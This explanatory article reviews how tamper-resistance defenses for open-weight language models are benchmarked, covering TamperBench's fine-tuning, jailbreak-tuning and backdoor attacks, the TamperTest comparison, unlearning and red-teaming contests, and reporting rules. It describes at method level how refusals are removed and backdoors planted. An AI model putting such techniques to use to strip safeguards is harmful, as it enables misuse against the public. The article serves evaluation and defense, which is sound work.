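Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with four well-known defenses: TAR, LAT, RR and Vaccine, which disturbs a model's internal representations during safety training. The Vaccine paper measured harmfulness with BeaverTails, which the TAR and RR papers did not use. None of these three papers used StrongREJECT. The tests of general ability also differed, ranging from MT-Bench, which grades conversations, to SST2, in which the model labels sentences as positive or negative.

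Tests meant to measure the same kind of harmfulness can disagree. Across 48 combinations of models and attacks, changes in StrongREJECT scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The correlation was only 0.54 with Policy-Eval, which grades answers against Meta's and OpenAI's usage rules. A defense's rank on one test is therefore at best a rough guide to its rank on another.

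### TamperBench's attacks

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026, applies the same attacks and tests to every model. Its main comparison covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different built-in defense (TAR, LAT, RR, CRL or ReFAT) and published by that defense's developers. CRL clusters a model's internal representations of harmful requests so that the model can't answer them in detail. ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing when its internal signal for refusal is missing.

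The suite has nine attacks. The table gives the average harmfulness after six of them, for the most harmful model that met the utility constraint.

| Attack | Training data | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Harmful requests framed to set helpfulness against caution | 0.84 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | Harmful requests and answers | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Harmful requests and answers | 0.81 |
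| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Harmful requests that share a fixed phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful requests and answers in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Harmful requests framed as an ordinary setting | 0.76 |

The other three attacks are full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning, both on harmless text from books, and the embedding attack, which alters the model's internal representation of a prompt.

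After these attacks, every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most severe attack on 14 of the 21 models. If all nine attacks were equally strong, each would come first on only two or three models, so jailbreak-tuning's lead is unlikely to be luck. But the lead is small, since an attacker who fine-tuned the whole model without jailbreak-tuning would do about 0.02 worse on average.

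Fine-tuning on harmless text also made models more harmful, with an average score of 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This figure probably overstates the risk from accidents, because it comes from a search for the most damaging settings, which an ordinary user adapting a model has no reason to choose.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two larger models, using LoRA with only 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached a score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger models were therefore no more resistant than the smaller ones in this test, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the leading open-weight models are much larger than either.

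### Opposite effects of post-training

A base model has only been through pretraining and tends to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training seemed to leave some resistance to tampering in Qwen3, but in Llama 3 the post-trained models ended up more harmful than the base models after tampering.

The table gives average harmfulness after malicious attacks, as scored by StrongREJECT's small fine-tuned grader.

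| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The main results use a larger language model as the grader, which gives higher scores but shows the same pattern. For Qwen3-4B, its scores average 0.84 for the base model and 0.76 for the post-trained one. Scores from the two graders are therefore not interchangeable, even though both are called StrongREJECT.

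The separate ratings for refusal and answer quality explain much of the difference. After tampering, both 8-billion-parameter Llama models refused about 10 percent of harmful requests, but the post-trained one scored higher because its answers were slightly more specific and convincing. Instruction training had taught it to answer questions well, and it kept this skill after the attack. Post-trained Qwen3-4B refused more often than its base model (15 percent versus 9 percent) but also gave weaker answers.

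Small models can look resistant for the same reason. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base version of Qwen3-8B, because its answers were worse. The two models refused at similar rates, 12 and 10 percent. A final score also doesn't show how a model scored before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest results in the study, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering.

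### Seven defenses rebuilt

Hossain and colleagues also wrote or adapted code for seven defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings from the original papers. They ran the same attacks and sweeps on these 21 additional defended models.

A re-implemented defense may fail because of a mistake in the new code, so the researchers first checked each re-implementation in a narrower test. The table compares the results of those checks with the results of the malicious attacks in the full suite.

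| Defense | Result in the narrower check | Result in the full suite |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 | Little or no benefit |
| CRL | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% | Little or no benefit |
| SDD | Resisted fine-tuning on 10 examples | Little or no benefit |
| RSN-Tune | No effect, with either the new or the original code | Little or no benefit |
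| T-Vaccine | 7% harmful answers after training on 10% harmful data | General ability collapsed on Llama, harmfulness stayed high |
| CTRL | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 | General ability collapsed on Llama, harmfulness stayed high |
| TAR | Average harmfulness fell from 0.760 to 0.717 | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, no effect on the other two |

"Little or no benefit" means that average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended control's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

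Six of the seven defenses passed a check under conditions close to those their developers intended, so faulty code probably does not explain most of the failures. RSN-Tune, which is meant to protect the neurons responsible for refusals, did not pass. It was designed only for harmless fine-tuning, and the null result with the original code suggests that the problem lies in the method or its settings.

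The re-implementations differ from the originals. Hossain and colleagues trained SDD with a learning rate 40 times the published one, because the published rate had little effect. They ran CTRL for 5 passes through the data instead of 50, because 50 passes had badly damaged the model. These changes seem reasonable, but the defenses' developers could fairly ask for a test with settings they choose.

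TAR's results depend heavily on whether the published model or a re-implementation is tested. After malicious attacks, the model that TAR's developers published refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the undefended control. A refusal scores zero for harmfulness, so the published model's average harmfulness was at most 0.62, while the re-implemented version averaged 0.79. The published model is clearly more resistant, but it had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack.

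### Gaps in the suite

TamperBench tests whether a model will answer harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study safeguards that rely on the model lacking harmful knowledge, such as filtering pretraining data or unlearning. Their software can run WMDP, but their results don't show whether these safeguards would resist tampering better than refusals.

The study is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove from models of this size, but it didn't measure what the tampered models could help someone do. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, which announced the results, mentions the concern that people could use open-weight models to get instructions for making hazardous chemicals. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether such instructions would work.

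Eight of TamperBench's nine attacks involve fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since manipulating prompts or internal representations takes far fewer resources. The ninth attack, which manipulates embeddings, is of this kind, but it was run with only one group of settings. The suite also leaves out abliteration, which removes the internal direction a model uses to represent refusal. This omission is notable because "abliterated" is a common label for tampered models on Hugging Face. TamperBench therefore did not test ReFAT against abliteration, which ReFAT simulates in training and was designed to resist.

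New attacks are fairly easy to add. A researcher writes the attack itself, and the existing software handles the sweep and the tests.

### Why TamperTest ranks TAR last

TamperTest covers three of the defenses in TamperBench, and its results for TAR seem to contradict TamperBench's. In TamperBench, TAR was the only published defense that clearly reduced harmfulness after malicious attacks. In TamperTest, TAR ranked last of eleven models, behind models with no defense.

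| | TamperBench | TamperTest |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as unsafe | Answering harmful requests | Answering hazardous biology questions correctly |
| Attacks | Nine, mostly with a sweep of settings | Four, with one learning rate |
| When the test takes place | After the attack | Before the attack and after every 100 steps |
| Lost general ability | Excludes attacks that cost more than 10% | Multiplies safety by general ability |
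| RR | About as tamperable as the control | 0.297, compared with 0.316 for an undefended model |
| LAT | About as tamperable as the control | 0.321, compared with 0.316 |
| TAR | Less harmful, at a large cost in ability | 0.145, the lowest score |

Most of the disagreement comes from how each benchmark treats damage that the defense does to the model before the attack. TamperBench compares the tampered model with the defended one, so TAR's loss of ability before the attack doesn't affect its harmfulness score. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by ability, so the same loss lowers TAR's score at every step.

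Applying TamperTest's formula to TamperBench's numbers shows the effect. With one minus worst-case harmfulness as safety, and MMLU-Pro before the attack as ability, the scores are

TAR: (1 − 0.76) × 0.18 = 0.043

undefended control: (1 − 0.88) × 0.45 = 0.054.

TAR now ranks below the control, although its safety is twice as high. On both benchmarks, TAR makes a model safer but much less capable, and the benchmarks differ mainly in how they weight safety and capability.

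The two benchmarks' results agree more closely for RR and LAT. In TamperTest, neither defense differed reliably from the undefended model. In TamperBench, models with either defense refused about as rarely as the control after malicious attacks. The benchmarks use different measures, so one result does not replicate the other, but neither gives good evidence that these two defenses resist fine-tuning.

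Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to be robust under the red-teaming in their own suite. Neither outside benchmark supports a broader claim.

### Public contests

The developers of a benchmark choose its attacks. A public challenge could bring in other people's ideas by releasing a protected model, letting outsiders change its weights, and measuring how much of the restricted ability they recover. Several contests since 2023 have dealt with related problems, but the four described below did not directly test resistance to weight changes.

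The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning challenge had the largest turnout, with 1,121 teams. Like TamperBench, it was a response to inconsistent metrics, which made direct comparisons between unlearning methods impossible, according to Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*. The contest used a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Entrants wrote algorithms to remove the influence of certain people's photographs from the model, and the organizers ran the attacks.

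Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, explain the scoring. The organizers trained many models with the photographs and applied each entrant's algorithm to them. They also trained many models without the photographs. For each deleted photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct age group, then looked for the rule that best separated the two groups of models. If a rule makes its two kinds of mistake at rates a and b, the estimated difference between the groups is

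ε = max { log [(1 − δ − a) / b], log [(1 − δ − b) / a] },

where δ is a small fixed allowance. With δ = 0, a rule that is wrong half the time in both directions gives ε = 0, as it should if unlearning worked perfectly. A rule that is wrong 10 percent of the time gives ε = 2.2. The organizers kept the highest ε for each photograph, so an algorithm had to withstand the strongest rule they tried.

The organizers combined these values into a forgetting score and multiplied it by two ratios that compared the model's accuracy with that of a retrained model. Algorithms also had to finish in about a fifth of the time retraining would take. The best entries beat existing methods, and the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable when the organizers varied the evaluation.

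This test is more careful than most, but it examined only the models' outputs. Such a test can miss how easily a model regains a suppressed ability. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, for example, matched an English-only model's outputs almost perfectly but relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) moved the unlearning problem to language models. The organizers fine-tuned two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, to memorize short stories, invented personal details and real biographies. Entrants submitted unlearning code, which the organizers ran on forget and retain sets. They kept the sets private because an entrant with access to them could have retrained a model on the retain set alone.

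The final score was the average of three measures. The first combined twelve tests of what the model retained and forgot. The second came from a membership inference attack, which uses a model's loss to guess whether a text was in its training data. The third was MMLU accuracy, and entries for the larger model were disqualified if their accuracy fell below 0.371, which was 75 percent of the original score.

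| Team, 7-billion-parameter model | Memory tests | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| SHA256, disqualified | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

SHA256 had the highest final score, but its entry didn't count because its model had lost too much general ability to meet the minimum MMLU score.

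ZJUKLAB's result shows how a model can seem to have forgotten something without having lost it. The membership score is

1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|,

where AUC measures how well the attack separates texts the model saw from texts it didn't, and 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.048 means that the AUC was about 0.98 or 0.02. Either way, the attack could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, although the model did very well on the memory tests. The team itself concludes in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that membership scores and measures of overlapping text are not enough to establish successful unlearning. None of the contest's three measures involved training the model again to see whether the information returned.

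OpenAI's red-teaming challenge on Kaggle was closer to a public attack contest, since outsiders looked for flaws in the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. ndurner, a participant, writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that prize-winning teams and honorable mentions presented their work at a closing symposium. ndurner's favorite project added made-up reasoning about an invented policy to the user's prompt. This got around the model's rules about whose instructions take priority, without changing its weights. Such a result exposes a weakness in the released model but doesn't measure how well its safeguards survive retraining.

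The Anti-BAD Challenge, a 2026 contest, gave entrants language models whose weights had been tampered with to add backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input. Entrants had to repair the models without harming ordinary performance. ACL's *Call for Participation* describes the aim as lightweight defenses for people who share models. A safeguard in an open-weight model, however, has to survive tampering without such repairs, because the person who downloads the model may be the attacker.

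SemEval's format would suit a tampering contest. Entrants could submit attack code, and the organizers could run it with a fixed amount of compute on a defended model and its undefended control. They could then rerun the code with new seeds and private test questions to check whether a winning attack had succeeded by luck.

### How a benchmark ages

A fixed benchmark becomes less informative as developers learn what it contains. TamperBench's software can tune a defense against a chosen attack, but if the final test uses the same attack, a good score may show only that the defense was fitted to that attack. This happened with the two tuned defenses that failed once the attack returned to full strength.

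Overfitting can happen even if no one tunes a defense. Suppose 20 teams submit defenses that do nothing, each with a true harmfulness of 0.85, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about

0.85 − 1.87 × 0.02 = 0.81

on average. That apparent gain of 0.04 is as large as the margin within which four of TamperBench's seven rebuilt defenses matched the control.

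Attacks also go out of date, and those in TamperBench have already changed once. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet, also called CRL, as a leading defense. In the KDD version, CRL has an average harmfulness of 0.85 after malicious attacks, the same as the undefended control, and a worst case of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the control. The earlier jailbreak-tuning attacks mixed 2 percent harmful data with harmless data, as an attacker might do to get past a company's filters. The later ones use only harmful data, since people can fine-tune downloaded weights without going through a filter. This change probably contributed to the different assessment of CRL. Citations of TamperBench in support of CRL rely on results from the older attacks.

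Adding stronger attacks to a public benchmark keeps it useful but also makes those attacks easy for attackers to use. TamperBench's code is public, and anyone can run a short command to search for the best attack settings on a chosen model. This probably adds little danger for now, because the attacks come from published papers and people already share tampered copies of popular models. Publishing attacks would be riskier if someone developed a defense that worked, since an attack that broke it could undo the protection of every copy already released. Evaluators could publish the result and keep the attack private, as AISI did with its prompt attack in Che and colleagues' study, but other researchers couldn't check the attack for mistakes.

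### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have dealt with similar problems. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Its gradient-based attacks reduce their step size when progress stalls. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

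A self-adjusting attack would be useful in tamper-resistance tests too. A fine-tuning program that cut the learning rate and returned to an earlier checkpoint whenever the loss jumped might have overcome TAR's early instability without anyone having to think of a longer warm-up. TamperBench's sweeps serve a similar purpose but need up to 40 training runs for each attack. Image benchmarks are also easier to standardize because researchers can limit how much an attacker may change each pixel. People who download a model can change its weights as much as they like, so a benchmark has to limit the attacker's effort instead.

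AutoAttack counts a classifier as correct on an image only if all four attacks fail on it. TamperBench takes the worst average over all requests, which can be a weaker test. If h(a, i) is the harmfulness of the answer to request i after attack a, then

max over a of [average over i of h(a, i)] ≤ average over i of [max over a of h(a, i)].

If two tampered models each fully answer a different half of the requests and refuse the rest, TamperBench's worst-case score would be 0.5, but an attacker who kept both models could get a full answer to every request. Combining models this way is easy when they fail by refusing, but if they fail by answering incorrectly, the attacker also has to recognize which answer is right.

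Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues later built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. They excluded types of defenses that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. A tampering leaderboard could require defended models to keep a minimum level of general ability, as SemEval did for unlearning. The published TAR model scored 40 percent of the control's MMLU-Pro score, so it would not meet SemEval's 75 percent requirement.

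RobustBench also accepts results from outsiders who design an attack for a particular defense, which makes it harder for a defense to score well by preparing only for AutoAttack. If a leaderboard for tamper-resistant safeguards had a similar rule, Qi and colleagues' result with the longer warm-up would have replaced TAR's original score.

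## What a durability report should state

Without a leaderboard of that kind, readers have to judge a safeguard from the report that its developer or an outside evaluator publishes. Many of the errors described so far were easy to miss because a report left out a detail, such as how many times the evaluator ran each attack.

### A broad claim and a bounded one

"This model resists fine-tuning" is a claim that no experiment could confirm, because it leaves open who fine-tunes the model, on what data and for how long. It is also hard to refute, since the developer can dismiss any successful attack as one the safeguard was never meant to stop. A bounded version, with invented numbers, could read:

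> Evaluators attacked the released 8-billion-parameter model with full-parameter and LoRA fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers, using at most 1,000 steps of 64 examples per run. For each method, they tried 60 settings, picked at random from learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ and warm-ups of 0 to 200 steps, then reran the most damaging setting with five new seeds. The highest accuracy in any run was 41 percent on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and the mean was 29 percent. The released model scores 26 percent before any attack, and the same model without the defense scores 71 percent. The defense lowers MMLU accuracy from 66 to 63 percent, and the most damaging attack lowers it to 60. Evaluators did not test pruning, changes to activations, or attackers with more than 64,000 examples.

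This is less impressive, but readers can see from it what the test covered, as a buyer can from a safe's burglary rating. They can also use it to do their own calculations. By the same reasoning as for a sweep in which every trial fails, up to 4.9 percent of settings could still beat the best of 60 random ones. Someone trying settings at random from the same range might therefore need only about 20 tries, on average, to get above 41 percent. The bound doesn't cover settings outside that range, such as a warm-up of 300 steps.

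The wording may also matter in court. Qi and colleagues cite legal opinions that developers could be liable for harm if they fail to protect their models from misuse through easy fine-tuning. A developer who had promised that a model "resists fine-tuning" would find that claim much harder to defend than the bounded version.

### What to report

The table lists the items a reader needs and an error that each one helps to prevent.

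| Item | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| The assumed attacker, and the attacks left out | Readers take resistance to fine-tuning for resistance to all tampering |
| The budget in steps, examples, tokens and computing power | An attack with many tiny steps looks more demanding than one with fewer, larger steps |
| The range of settings and the number of trials | A badly chosen learning rate passes for a strong defense |
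| The number of seeds and the score of every run | One failed run hides an attack that works on the next try |
| The worst result beside the mean | Twenty versions of a failed attack hide the one that works |
| Results for the undefended control | A weak attack makes the defense look strong |
| General ability without the defense, with it, and after the attack | A broken model passes for a safe one |
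| The exact prompts and scoring rules | A model that answers in sentences seems to know nothing |
| The released weights and code, with version numbers | Nobody can find the bugs, and readers confuse one version with another |

A report should list the score from each seed as well as the mean and standard deviation, which usually adds only a line. Suppose that five runs of an attack bring a model to 25, 26, 27, 29 and 63 percent. The attack did almost nothing in four runs and nearly succeeded completely in the fifth, but the mean of 34 and standard deviation of 16 suggest moderate recovery that varies somewhat from run to run.

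The description of the scoring format should include the settings used to generate the model's answers. When Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with their own code, they recorded the temperature (0.9), which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, and the maximum answer length (2,048 tokens). Without these details, another team that got a different harmfulness score couldn't tell whether the difference came from the attack or the sampling settings.

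The report should also state the rule for choosing data, because readers can't detect selection problems from the dataset's name alone. BeaverTails, the source of RepNoise's harmful examples, often contains the same question several times with different answers and conflicting safety labels. Qi and colleagues say a majority vote is needed to decide whether an example is safe. RepNoise's developers used the individual labels instead, so the training, attack and test data may have included some unsuitable examples.

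Qi and colleagues found this problem, and the faults in shuffling and loss calculation, by working with the developers' published code. Good documentation cannot replace code, because developers can describe only what they believe their program does.

A report should give the version number of the model it tested, because a name like "TAR" can refer to several models. TAR has two biosecurity checkpoints, and combining the best results from each would describe performance that neither achieved.

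### The checklist by Qi and colleagues

After their experiments on RepNoise and TAR, Qi and colleagues wrote a five-point checklist for evaluators:

1. Repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result, since a defender can't control which seed an attacker uses.
2. Use attack programs that many people have already used and tested.
3. Either limit the claim to attacks that the defense reliably withstands, or test thoroughly across everything the claim covers. For a claim about all fine-tuning, that includes learning rates, steps, datasets, warm-ups, and both full-parameter and low-rank training.
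4. Run common tests of safety and general ability to look for side effects. Removing weapons knowledge may, for example, weaken a model's refusals.
5. Be cautious about the word "unlearning". Before using it, change the prompt format and fine-tune the model on unrelated data to see whether the knowledge comes back.

The third point is the hardest to satisfy. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that covering so many settings is often a serious challenge, so most developers will have to narrow the claim. The checklist also omits two items from the table, the number of trials and an undefended control, although the researchers used a control in their own tests of RepNoise.

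The paper closes with three broader recommendations. Developers should state whether a defense is meant to withstand harmless changes, a limited set of attacks, or any adversary. If they claim it withstands adversaries, they should test it with adaptive attacks built for that defense. Evaluations should also be standardized and comprehensive, with several random seeds, several safety metrics, and tests of the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

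The first recommendation could help developers as well as readers. A defense that only stops ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident is still useful, and a developer who states that limit from the start has not failed when a determined attacker breaks the defense.

### Outside tests and missing documentation

Casper and colleagues go further, asking evaluators to test the full range of tampering, including pruning, merging a model with others, lowering its numerical precision, and training another model to copy it. They also call for open, standardized documentation of how developers manage risks.

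Developers have published little about tamper resistance so far. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language model families released in 2025, as of October that year. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, none mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only one model family, gpt-oss, came with tampering tests. The researchers caution that developers may have done work they did not report.

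The comparison of developers' claims with outside results is also a strong argument for testing by a second party. Developers know which attacks they prepared for, and have little incentive to keep looking for weaknesses once their defense passes their own tests. A report should therefore separate the developer's results from outside ones, and state who chose the attacks, who paid for the work, and whether the developer could veto publication.

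Outside testers can download the weights, but they may face legal risks for testing them or publishing an attack. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and that some impose terms or technical obstacles that hinder safety testing.

### What official documents require

In Europe, the main document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, which in practice means the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, but the Code is meant to help developers meet obligations in the EU's AI Act that are mandatory. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, as the Code itself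 states. Enforcement of the underlying rules starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

Signatories agree to make their safety measures "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and to account for how they release the model. For open weights, this most naturally means that a safeguard has to withstand people who can fine-tune the model freely. But the European Commission sets no budget, threshold or list of attacks, so developers can largely decide what "sufficiently" means.

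Fine-tuning also appears in an appendix on drawing out a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the appendix as requiring methods that match what potential misusers could do, such as fine-tuning. A developer who expects skilled attackers would therefore struggle to justify testing with prompts alone.

Signatories also have to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. The report has to explain how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities, and what access and resources the evaluators had. It must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Even a sample this small could be useful. Five random answers from TAR's second checkpoint to harmless biology questions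 would probably have shown that it often wrote nonsense.

The reporting rules don't cover seeds, the number of trials, or running the same attack on an undefended control. A developer could meet them while reporting only a single failed fine-tuning run. The AI Office might still object, because signatories also promise that their evaluations will be at least state of the art, and a single run is well short of that.

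After release, signatories have to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. That version could serve as the undefended control in a tamper-resistance test. Models that are about as safe as one already assessed are exempt. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a similar exception to the separate requirement for outside evaluations, and another for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator.

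The closest American document is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), released in January 2025 as a second draft for public comment. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST describes the draft's contents as voluntary best practices.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance advises developers to get the best possible performance in dangerous-capability tests by "adjusting prompts, software scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or other means". When developers interpret the results, they should allow for attackers who could put in more effort than the evaluators did. The institute's list of possible safeguards includes training that makes protections harder to remove with later fine-tuning.

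For safeguard tests, the draft recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, up to "direct access to the code and parameters that define the model". It suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards, which would provide a control. Developers should record the testers' goal, expertise, resources, access and time, and describe each capability evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

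As written, this is closer to a durability report than the European rules are, because it covers the attacker, the control and reproducibility. But developers can ignore it without penalty, and it sets no minimum number of attacks or trials.

STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, is also voluntary. It is designed for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results clearly and is not specific to tampering. A developer who uses it for a tampered model would still need to add the attack budget, the search and the seeds.

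### Reproducibility and misuse

Full reproducibility would require publishing the attack code, the best settings, the hazardous training text and perhaps the tampered model, all of which an attacker would also want. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers publish as much about their data and methods as they can without endangering the public. Under the European Commission's Code, developers give the AI Office a full report, redacted only where national security law requires it. They may publish a shorter summary that omits details that would weaken their safeguards.

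Most of the items in the table carry little risk if published. The number of trials, the score of every run, the worst result and the loss of general ability contain no instructions for making a weapon. Even the settings of a standard fine-tuning attack add little to what attackers can find in published papers. The danger comes from publishing the hazardous text, the tampered weights, or any new attack that defeats a defense people rely on.

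OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows one way to handle this. The company published the method and results of its worst-case study but did not release the tampered models. It also gave the nonprofits METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang a draft and non-public details of the training data and methods, and held a one-hour question session with them.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, added a new test of that skill with questions the model had not seen, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also clarified its assumptions about attackers with fewer resources.

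Having reviewers read a description of the test is much better than asking the public to trust an unseen test, but it is weaker than replication. Reviewers can notice from a description that an important dataset is missing, but they are much less likely to notice that a library function has overridden the random seed, as happened with TAR. Someone outside the company has to run the code to find that kind of error.

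The undefended control is harder to share unless the original model is already public, as with Llama. If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a new model before release, the undefended version still has that knowledge, and publishing it would defeat the purpose of the safeguard. The best solution is probably to let a trusted outside laboratory run identical attacks on both versions, on the developer's own computers if necessary, and publish the scores.

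Developers can also publish a second experiment that uses harmless data. For example, they could apply the same defense to an ordinary scientific subject and release everything, so that others can check the code and the statistics. This wouldn't prove that the defense works equally well on weapons knowledge, but it would expose many bugs without releasing hazardous text.

The timing of an outside test matters more for open-weight models than for most software. The test is most valuable before release, because nobody can repair the copies that people already have. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it before they publish. Signatories of the European Code can normally delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings by no more than 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the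 risk. That may be enough time to repair a model that people can only use through a company's own interface.
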